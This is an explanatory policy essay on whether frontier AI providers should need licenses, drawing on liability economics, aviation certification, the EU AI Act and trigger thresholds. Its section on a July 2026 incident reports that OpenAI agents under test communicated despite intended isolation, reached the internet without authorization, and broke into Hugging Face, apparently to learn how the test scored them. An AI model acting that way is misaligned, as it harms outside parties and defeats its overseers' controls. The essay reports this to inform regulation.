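# Mandatory licensing of the most important AI providers and its effect on resilience

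## What a license for AI providers is, and what resilience means

A license is permission that a person or company must get from a public authority before starting an activity. The authority grants it only to applicants who qualify. The holder must keep meeting the license's conditions, and the authority can revoke it. In the United States, for example, it is an offense for a bar to sell alcohol without a license. The license sets conditions such as closing hours, and a bar that serves minors can lose it.

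Mandatory licensing of AI would extend this arrangement to certain providers, the companies that develop AI models or supply access to them. Most proposals would cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A law could also cover systemically important providers, whose failure would disrupt many organizations or essential services at once. Supporters expect licensing to make society more resilient, while opponents expect it to leave the market to a few large firms and to add government orders to the ways a service can stop.

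*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it to users. The law could require a license at any of them. In an example from Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model in one of those centers and another to release it. Lawmakers could instead require one license before development begins, or a license for deployment alone, with conditions on how the company trained the model. Smith warns against looking only at deployment, because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured data center before anyone applies to release it.

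### The scale of instruments

Governments have lighter tools than licensing. The table lists the tools by how much they require of a firm in advance, from least to most.

| Instrument | What the law demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Whoever wrongfully causes harm pays for it afterward | A shop compensates a customer who slipped on its wet floor |
| Disclosure | The firm publishes certain facts | A food company prints the ingredients on the packet |
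| Registration | The firm tells an authority about the activity and does not wait for permission | A hobbyist enters a drone in the aviation authority's register |
| Audit | An outsider checks the firm against a standard | An accountant examines a listed company's yearly accounts |
| License | The firm waits for permission, then keeps to the conditions | A bar obtains a liquor license |

A registered firm can carry on even if the authority does nothing, but a firm that has applied for a license has to wait for a decision. A slow or understaffed office can therefore delay an applicant by months while having very little effect on a registered firm. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which has to show that it is fit to begin, whereas in a lawsuit the injured person usually has to show that the firm did something wrong.

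In practice the tools overlap, since a license often requires audits and disclosure. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager of a 2023 white paper, starts with agreed safety standards, followed by ways to give regulators a view into development, such as disclosure rules and whistleblower protection. It then turns to compliance, where the options range from voluntary certification through binding rules with penalties to a licensing regime. It suggests licensing only with a "perhaps", and lists as an open question whether licensing would be warranted and feasible at the time.

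People use the terms "license" and "register" loosely, which causes confusion. Smith describes a licensing system as one in which developers "register" with a government body that then makes them follow certain practices. A duty to register is a license only if the authority can refuse the applicant or later withdraw its permission; otherwise it is a filing obligation, though perhaps a heavy one.

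### Why ask for permission in advance

Relying on lawsuits after harm occurs is cheaper than regulating in advance for everyone who never causes harm, so anyone arguing for regulation in advance has to explain why the threat of a lawsuit is not enough. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared the two methods in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), and his comparison still frames the question. He named four factors that decide between them: whether the firm could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, and what each method costs to run.

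Liability is weaker when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes or has a chance of escaping suit. Let *p* be the yearly probability of an accident, *H* the harm it would do, *W* the firm's total assets and *q* the chance that victims can prove who caused the harm. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. The firm's expected bill is *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *W*, because victims cannot collect more than the firm owns.

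Suppose a provider has assets of $10 billion and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster (all figures here are invented). Society's expected loss is $100 million a year. The provider can't pay more than its assets, so its expected bill is at most $10 million a year, or $5 million if victims could prove the cause only half the time. If a safeguard costing $50 million a year would remove the risk entirely, it would save society twice what it costs, but a provider that considered only its expected legal bill would turn it down.

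Both weaknesses plausibly apply to frontier models. An engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company is worth. Proof would also be hard, because an attacker may have used several models along with a search engine and a textbook. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the provider may have no record of the use.

Shavell's other two factors can favor liability. The simpler one is running costs, which can be lower under liability because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong and somebody sues, while a licensing office has to examine every applicant, including the harmless ones.

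The more serious difficulty is that the authority may misjudge the risk. If the authority in the example believes the yearly risk is one in ten thousand, it will estimate the expected loss at $10 million and see no reason to require the $50 million safeguard. If it believes the risk is one in a hundred, it may require a measure that costs $500 million but actually prevents an expected loss of only $100 million. A firm that faces liability makes its own estimate, which should be more accurate if the firm knows the technology better than the authority does.

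AI providers do seem to have had this advantage, at least when the licensing debate began. In March 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a Senate committee that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Smith found the same gap a year later and thought it would affect whichever agency had to write the licensing rules.

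A partial answer is that the providers did not know enough either. Anderljung and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that researchers have repeatedly found abilities through later techniques such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Smith adds that leading developers have discovered safety problems after release. If neither the firm nor the authority knows the risk, there is much less reason to leave the decision with the firm, and a license that depends on testing could produce knowledge that neither had. The authority would still need people who can judge the tests, because otherwise it would be approving whatever the applicant chose to report.

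In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) modeled how both methods go wrong: regulation because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Neither is necessarily better, and using both together is generally an advantage. In the earlier paper, Shavell left ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and put significant hazards to health or the environment under direct regulation. By that division, a chatbot that quotes a customer the wrong fare is a matter for a lawsuit, and a model that can help design a pathogen should be regulated directly.

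This supports rules that apply before harm occurs, but it is not enough to justify licensing, because a binding safety standard with inspections does this too and lets firms start without asking permission. Requiring permission in advance needs a further reason, and the best candidate is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Once a provider has published a model's parameters, copies spread and no inspector can recall them. The case for a license is weaker when a provider keeps the model on its own servers and can change or withdraw it.

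### Resilience, and two kinds of shock

Resilience is the ability to withstand a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. Here it describes the hospitals, banks, city governments and households that depend on AI or are exposed to it, so it differs from the provider's reliability. Customers of a provider that rarely fails may still be unable to cope when it does, and a hospital that can go back to paper for a week is resilient even if its provider is mediocre.

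Two kinds of shock matter for licensing. The first is misuse, in which somebody uses a capable AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's network. The victims may never have been customers of the provider or even heard of it. The second is provider failure, meaning any event that stops a provider from supplying its service, such as a technical fault, a bankruptcy or a court order. This harms the provider's customers and the people they serve.

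A model can be dangerous although nobody depends on it. Imagine one that can break into well-defended networks, and that its provider has shown to only twenty outside testers. Its withdrawal would interrupt almost nothing. Then imagine an older, modest model that drafts discharge letters in three hundred hospitals. It would be of little use to an attacker, yet its loss would hold up patients the same afternoon. (Both cases and their numbers are invented.)

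In *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025), Noam objected that most critics of AI concentrate on the harm it might cause and barely discuss what happens when AI systems themselves break down. His evidence, as he acknowledges, comes largely from older kinds of software, but it shows how much damage a failure can do. The security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with a logic error that its testing had missed, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines canceled more than 5,000 flights, had to reset over 40,000 servers by hand and lost about $500 million. CrowdStrike's product was a defensive tool, and its failure caused so much trouble because so many organizations relied on it.

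Noam also applies the economics of liability to this kind of shock. Technology companies commonly accept no liability for losses caused by outages, so they spend too little on preventing them, and he expects some form of regulation to be inevitable. He thinks insurers will not fill the gap because they cannot estimate the probability that an AI system coordinating many others will fail. His argument leaves open what form the regulation should take. Some of the protection he describes is up to customers. Companies such as Netflix and Capital One already spread their work across several cloud providers, and this did not require licensing.

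Protecting against one of the two shocks can also make the other worse. An authority that shuts down a dangerous model protects potential victims of misuse but cuts off everyone who had built the model into their work. Whether licensing improves resilience depends on both effects.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea reached the US Senate on April 19, 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Matheny appeared before a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee. Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress should do differently this time, having waited too long with the internet. Matheny worried that others would steal or misuse American models to build cyber and biological weapons. "We need a licensing regime," he said, covering the models, the computing power behind them and the release of trained models for anyone to copy. He said the government should be able to require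 security guarantees before tools above a certain size and capability are deployed.

An open letter had just called for a pause in AI development, and all three witnesses rejected the idea. Matheny thought a verifiable international agreement to pause would be close to impossible, so licensing came up at that hearing as a step one country could take while development continued. He also suggested much milder steps, such as using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report when they train very large models. Another witness, Josh Lospinoso, doubted that any barrier would last long. He told the senators that guarding models gains time, but the knowledge behind them spreads anyway.

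Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the proposal to a wide audience on May 16, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In written testimony quoted by VICE, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Several senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a new federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the plan "isn't ready for prime time".

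In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into an outline for a law. The text from Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. An independent oversight body would run the licensing system and could audit companies that applied for a license. Developers would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. Injured people would also gain a right to sue, so the outline combines regulation in advance with liability, much as Shavell recommends.

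The outline also shows that the meaning of "licensing" was unsettled. Its heading uses the term "licensing regime", but the sentence below it requires companies to "register", and the outline doesn't specify when the body could refuse or withdraw a license. None of its four required programs covers what customers would do if a provider stopped operating. In 2023, advocates justified licensing by pointing to dangerous capabilities and said little about dependence on providers.

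Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation ready by the end of that year. Congress did not enact the framework, and the political mood changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, the hearing was about winning a race with China, and he urged lawmakers not to let ill-considered rules slow American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. According to one account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman now called requiring government approval before a model's release "disastrous".

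As of October 2026, no US statute requires a license to develop or release a frontier model. President Trump's June 2026 executive order is voluntary, as Roll Call noted. A House discussion draft followed within days. It would have a federal center write voluntary standards and would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

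## How licensing a company differs from certifying a product

A product certification confirms that a product or design meets a stated standard, while a license permits a person or company to carry on an activity. Civil aviation uses both. Before an airline can carry paying passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the airplane's design, the factory, the individual airplane, the airline and the pilots. US law calls all five approvals "certificates", although those for the factory, the airline and the pilots are licenses in substance.

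### The five approvals in aviation

The type certificate covers the design. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), sets out the rules for it. The manufacturer submits drawings, calculations and test reports, and the FAA checks for itself whether the design meets the airworthiness rules and has no unsafe feature. An airplane with a new type of turbine engine must complete at least 300 hours of test operation. After certification, minor changes need only a simplified approval, as long as they don't appreciably affect weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. A major change needs new evidence, and a change so extensive that the FAA would have to examine almost everything again needs a new certificate.

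When an aircraft design loses its type certificate, it affects every operator. In June 1979, after a crash in Chicago, the FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate and grounded all US DC-10s for about five weeks.

The production certificate covers the manufacturer. To issue it, the FAA examines the company's quality system, meaning its written procedures for checking suppliers, testing finished aircraft, isolating faulty parts and dealing with defects that show up in service. The company must name an accountable manager and let inspectors into its plants and those of its suppliers. It can revise its procedures subject to FAA review, but it must immediately report any change that may affect airworthiness, and it needs approval to move the factory or add a model. Without the certificate, the company loses its normal route for producing new aircraft, but aircraft it has already delivered keep their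 airworthiness certificates.

The FAA issues a separate airworthiness certificate for each airplane if it matches the approved design and is in condition for safe flight. The owner can then maintain and repair the airplane for decades without a new decision, as long as the work follows the maintenance rules. Withdrawing the certificate grounds only that airplane.

The FAA must investigate whether an airline applying for an operating certificate has adequate equipment and can operate safely, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Air carrier operating certificates*. The certificate comes with operations specifications, a detailed list of what the airline may do, such as whether it may carry hazardous materials. The airline can change its fares freely but needs an amendment to go beyond the list. The FAA can also amend the list on its own initiative when safety and the public interest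 require it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amending operations specifications* (2013). The certificate lasts until the airline surrenders it or the FAA takes it away, according to eCFR's *Duration and surrender of certificate and operations specifications*. If the FAA takes it away, the whole airline must stop flying, even if its fleet is in perfect order, but another airline could lease the airplanes and fly them.

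Pilots have to pass written and flight tests and stay medically fit. A pilot can change employers without a new license, though moving to a different type of airliner takes further training and an added rating. If the FAA revokes a pilot's license, the airline assigns another pilot.

### The same layers in AI

Each of these approvals has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Approval in aviation | Counterpart in AI | What an authority would examine | What would stop if the authority withdrew it |
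|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | One version of a model | Its abilities and built-in safeguards | Every service that runs on that version |
| Production certificate | The company that develops models | Security, testing and the handling of unreleased models | Development of new models |
| Airworthiness certificate | One deployed system, such as a hospital's assistant with its tools and filters | The exact setup in use | That system |
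| Operating certificate | The company that runs the service | Monitoring, capacity and response to incidents | All of that company's services |
| Pilot's license | The person who supervises the system | Training and competence | That person's work with it |

The comparison with airplanes is weak for inspections of individual copies. The FAA certifies each airplane because manufacturing can introduce a flaw into one and not the next. Copies of a model are identical, so checking every copy would be pointless, but the tools and filters that customers put around the model vary a great deal. An authority would therefore have more reason to examine each customer's setup than each copy of the model.

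AI companies also combine roles that aviation keeps apart. Boeing builds airplanes and United flies them, while OpenAI both trains its models and runs the service through which most customers reach them. If OpenAI lost the right to operate, no other company could offer the same models unless OpenAI had already arranged for one to host them. The third difficulty is that pilots are licensed, but most people who use AI hold no license related to it. Doctors and lawyers do hold professional licenses, and a law could attach duties to those without creating a new license.

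### Differences between the two

First, a regulator that licenses a company evaluates the organization rather than its product, and the FAA's transfer rules illustrate the difference. A manufacturer can transfer a type certificate to another company, and an airworthiness certificate goes with the airplane when the owner sells it. A production certificate is not transferable, presumably because the FAA examined one organization's staff and procedures and a buyer would bring its own. If one AI company took over another, a certificate for a model could likewise transfer with the model, but the regulator would need to consider whether the new owner was fit to hold the license.

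Licensing can also happen earlier, before a company trains anything. An authority can certify a product only when there is something to examine, usually shortly before sale.

In aviation, certifying a product and licensing a company differ more in the continuing duties they impose than in how long they last. Type certificates, which cover a design, and production certificates, which cover a manufacturer, both last until the holder surrenders them or the FAA withdraws them or sets an end date. The holder of a type certificate must report serious defects and correct the design when the FAA requires it, whereas the holder of a production certificate must keep a whole organization working properly every day.

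When a certified product changes, somebody has to compare the new version with the approved one and decide whether the approval still holds. Under company licensing, the authority can instead check whether the company follows a sound procedure for making changes. The company can then release an update without anyone having to decide whether it created a new product.

The difference in remedies matters most to the people who depend on a provider. Suppose one company supplied both invented models described earlier, the new one that can break into networks and the older one used in three hundred hospitals. If an authority withdraws the new model's certificate, the hospitals are unaffected. If it suspends the company's license, it may stop both models, unless it limits the order to the new one. Licensing gives the authority more power over a company that is careless in everything it does, but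 suspending a license can cause more disruption than withdrawing a certificate when only one product is at fault.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that applies product-safety methods to AI. It classifies systems as high-risk according to their use. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and safety components of regulated products such as machinery. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties did not yet apply in October 2026.

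For most uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Selling the system without this assessment would be illegal, but the requirement is not a license because the provider doesn't need permission from any authority.

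Outside assessment is the exception. A provider of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can assess itself only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU recognizes. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state. The notified body examines the documentation and the provider's quality management system, then audits the provider periodically. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years before renewal, and the body can suspend or withdraw it sooner. AI in a medical device or a machine goes through the existing procedure for that product, which may also involve a notified body.

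The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system goes on learning in use, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and those do not count as substantial modifications. A company could retrain a hospital triage tool every month on new patient records, within limits it documented at the start, without repeating the assessment. If it then extended the tool from adults to children, it would probably have to assess the tool again.

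Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can investigate a system after it is sold and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be certified

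The EU procedure depends on an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single one. The same model may write poetry, repair software and answer medical questions, so an assessor could never test every use.

Updates are a second problem. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that providers adjust their models almost weekly. Suppose a provider issues an update every week, the authority classes one update in ten as major, and each major update needs an eight-week review (these figures are invented). The provider would need about five reviews a year. If the authority did them one at a time, some version of the model would be under review for about 42 weeks out of 52. If only one update in fifty counted as major, the provider would need about one review a year. The number of reviews therefore depends almost entirely on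 how the authority defines a major update.

Aviation has a workable way to decide whether a change to an airplane is minor. An engineer can calculate how a heavier wing will affect the airplane's balance before anyone builds it. An AI provider, however, often cannot tell which abilities an update has altered until it tests the result, so it may not know in advance whether the change is minor.

The third problem is that much of a system's behavior depends on things outside the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that some models perform better when the operator gives them more computing time. They also imagine a company with two models, one that acts skillfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker one that has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but using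 them together would be dangerous. Conversely, safeguards such as filters can make a system safer than the model inside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se".

These objections are strong against certifying a general-purpose model once for all uses, but much weaker against certifying a system for a stated use. A hospital that buys an assistant for discharge letters can fix the model version, the tools and the filters, and an assessor can test that combination. An assessor could also report a narrow finding about the model itself, for example that a specific version, with specific safeguards switched on, refused to help design a pathogen in a specific set of tests. This finding would be useful, but valid only until the next important update.

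The FAA also writes special conditions for design features that its rules did not foresee, to reach the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. This works because decades of flying have established what that level is. No comparable level exists for frontier models, so an authority might have to ask the provider for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

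### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than its public services have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model that mainly drove the attack was for internal research only.

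During training on May 12, an OpenAI agent left a message for others, and on May 26 one reached the internet without authorization. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. On July 8 the agents found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and on July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company announced on July 21 that its agents were involved.

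Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them.

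OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover and had the right to remove non-public information. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. The figures for the attack therefore have some independent support, but the account of what went wrong inside the company comes mostly from OpenAI.

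Product certification would not have covered this incident, because the company did not intend to sell the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public services would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If so, an assessor could have tested the public product and correctly passed it, and the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. A license that applied only to deployment would not have covered the incident either.

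The failures were organizational. One internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. An authority could have asked about these signs only if its legal powers had covered development and internal testing.

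A license covering development would regulate AI models before their release. So would a binding rule on internal tests, with inspections but no license. Product regulation can also cover this stage if lawmakers want it to. For example, the FAA requires a manufacturer to get a special airworthiness certificate for experimental flight before flying a prototype. The certificate normally lasts three years when the purpose is research and development. An AI version would be a permit to test an unreleased model under stated precautions.

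It is uncertain whether any of these would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had controls that were supposed to isolate the agents, so it could easily have met a condition that only required such controls. To help, the authority would have had to demand proof that the controls worked against these particular models, and to learn of the signs in May while there was time to act.

### The case for regulating the developer

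A year before the incident, Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for entity-based regulation, in which the law generally covers large AI developers as organizations rather than particular models or uses. One reason they give is that some risks don't come from any particular model. For example, a company may guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both.

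Ball and Ramakrishnan's other argument concerns definitions. If the law imposes duties whenever a company releases a new model, somebody has to decide what counts as new, which is hard because companies constantly combine, adjust and extend their existing models. Rules that list dangerous properties create a worse problem, because a company can avoid regulation by not looking for those properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add serious risk, so that no legal consequence would depend on where one model ends and another begins.

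As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. A company might try to escape by dividing the spending among subsidiaries. They answer that banking and labor law already treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers, and recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure able to withstand attacks.

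Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so none of this is an argument for licensing. The options they describe range from simple disclosure to the treatment of nuclear power plants, where each site needs an operating license and inspection is continuous.

Rules for companies have their own weakness, because a company can write excellent procedures and not follow them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Boeing held a production certificate, which required it to control its manufacturing process and keep records, but it could not produce any record of employees removing the panel. An inspector who read only the quality manual could easily have concluded that all was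 well. AI may be more prone to this problem, because an inspector can check an aircraft for missing bolts, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI company's testing is thorough enough.

Supporters of product certification can also reply that it already covers the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does. This is true of pills already in the pharmacy, but the next batch may be contaminated, so the US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories. Aircraft rules go further by requiring the manufacturer to report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them and to have a quality system that deals with problems that appear years after sale.

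A well-designed product regime can therefore cover much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, but only for products that somebody intends to sell. One of their examples is a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on the financial markets. That developer would have no reason to apply for a certificate, however risky its work. Only a law that regulates the developer or the activity would apply to it.

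### Private certification with protection from lawsuits

Ball proposed a third design in 2025, in which the government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards meant to stop them from competing on leniency. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer joined and met its certifying body's heightened standard of care, the law would protect it from liability when customers misuse its models.

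This kind of certificate resembles a license in that an outside body examines the company and can cover its research practices as well as its products. Unlike a license, it is voluntary. A developer that refuses it or loses it can keep operating and faces lawsuits like any other business. Withdrawing the certificate would therefore not cut off hospitals that use the company's products, but it would not stop a reckless company either.

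Competition might also produce better methods than one government office would. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he wants different approaches to compete. The drawback is that victims of misuse could no longer recover damages from a certified developer. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may have no money or may never be found.

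The incentive to join is weakest where the danger is greatest, because relief from liability is a small reward when liability is too weak to make a company careful. The hypothetical provider in the earlier liability example expected a legal bill of at most $10 million a year, so protection from lawsuits would be worth no more than that to it. If the private body required the $50 million safeguard, a provider that considered only its legal bill would not join. Real companies may place a higher value on legal certainty and a good reputation.

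The protection would also have been irrelevant in the Hugging Face case, where no customer misused anything. It gives developers no new reason to prepare for provider failure, since technology companies already commonly disclaim liability for outages in their contracts. A certifying body could require a plan for keeping customers supplied, but Ball does not mention one among the possible safeguards, which include resistance to manipulation and monitoring for illicit use.

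## Deciding which providers and systems need a license

A licensing law must specify in advance which companies have to apply. It needs a trigger, a measurable threshold that brings a company or model under the law. Recent American proposals for regulating frontier AI base their triggers on the computing power used to train a model, the model's score on a test, or the size of the company. Financial regulators in Europe use a fourth measure, how much others depend on a supplier. These rules and proposals attach different duties to their triggers, but a licensing law could use any of the four.

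### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In September 2025, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require a developer to take part in a federal testing program before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

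The developer would count the operations used in training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens of training data would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. An authority could check this estimate against the developer's computing bills. But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives no rules for counting, so it is unclear whether a developer must include failed training runs or the operations a larger model performed to generate training data for the new one.

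The main attraction of this trigger is that an authority could require a license before any training takes place, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance. Compute is also easier to observe than a model's abilities and tends to rise with them, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out. The article also warns that better algorithms can make models much more capable without a matching increase in compute, which would leave some high-risk systems below the threshold.

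Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A company that trained inefficiently could pass 10²⁶ operations and produce a mediocre chatbot, while a specialist biology model could be dangerous at a tiny fraction of that. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded, addressed this for biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Counts of training operations also exclude the extra computing time that an operator can give a finished model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan observed can improve its performance.

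### Tested capability

Testing a model measures the danger more directly. Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told federal agencies to develop a classified set of tests for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order does not define that term, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but it gave the agencies until August 1 to set the threshold.

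This benchmark would miss any danger unrelated to hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks would not be a covered model, so a licensing law would need a separate test for each danger it was meant to address. The benchmark could also include too much. Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to exploit or repair it, so a tool built for defenders could score as high as one built for attackers.

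A capability test also can't determine on its own who needs a license to begin training, because it requires a model that has already been trained. Regulators would also need a way to choose which models to test. Under the executive order, developers come forward voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major ones decline. A mandatory law could not rely on volunteers, but no agency could test every model. In practice, the law would need a first filter that is easy to apply, such as training compute, to select models for testing.

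Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training a model on them. But developers also can't tell how close they are to the threshold unless the agencies share their assessments, which the order leaves to the agencies' judgment. If a license depended on such a test, a company that failed it would have trouble challenging the result in court.

### Company size

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a two-part test in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework would cover developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, but only if they also build models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Without the training requirement, it would cover a bank that spends more than $1 billion a year on fraud detection but has never trained a large model.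 Anthropic has since written a bill based on the framework and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan had already suggested the $1 billion threshold for research spending. Anthropic's revenue test also covers companies that sell a lot of AI but spend less on research.

The company's accountants would measure the revenue, and outside auditors could check their work. Total revenue is easy to verify, but AI revenue is harder because companies sell AI together with other products and services. For example, if a search engine uses a model to choose its advertisements, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising income comes from AI.

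These details hardly matter for the largest developers. In a May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of more than $47 billion, which is more than 94 times its proposed line. The details matter for much smaller companies, which the line is meant to spare. A hypothetical startup with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would escape the rules even if it trained a very dangerous model. Anthropic based its thresholds on what it currently believes is needed to train a dangerous model. It acknowledged that the necessary compute may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

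A provider's size is also only a rough guide to how much its customers depend on it. Revenue from a marketing department counts the same as revenue from an emergency room, even though the marketing department can usually wait a day for service to be restored.

### Dependence by others

If the law is meant to protect society against provider failure, regulators have to estimate what would happen to everyone else if a provider stopped operating. Bank regulators have been doing this for more than a decade. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the world's largest banks each year to identify those whose failure would do the most damage.

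The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a method for scoring banks by the damage their failure would cause. The method deliberately excludes how likely a bank is to fail, so a careful bank can score as high as a reckless one. The same approach makes sense for deciding which AI providers need a license, because a provider with an excellent safety record may still be the one that most hospitals rely on.

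The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent:

- Size, measured by the bank's total exposures, which are roughly its loans, investments and commitments.
- Cross-border activity, measured by what it owes and what others owe it outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness, measured by its dealings with other financial institutions and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability, which concerns how hard the bank would be to replace. The indicators are the payments it handles, the assets it holds for clients, the securities it helps clients issue and its trading volume.
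- Complexity, measured by holdings that would be slow and expensive to untangle, such as privately negotiated derivatives.

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 points. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, plus any others that were on the previous year's list or that national supervisors add. The committee averages the indicators within each category, giving some of the substitutability indicators less weight than others, and then averages the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more, equivalent to an average share of 1.3 percent, goes on the list and must hold extra capital.

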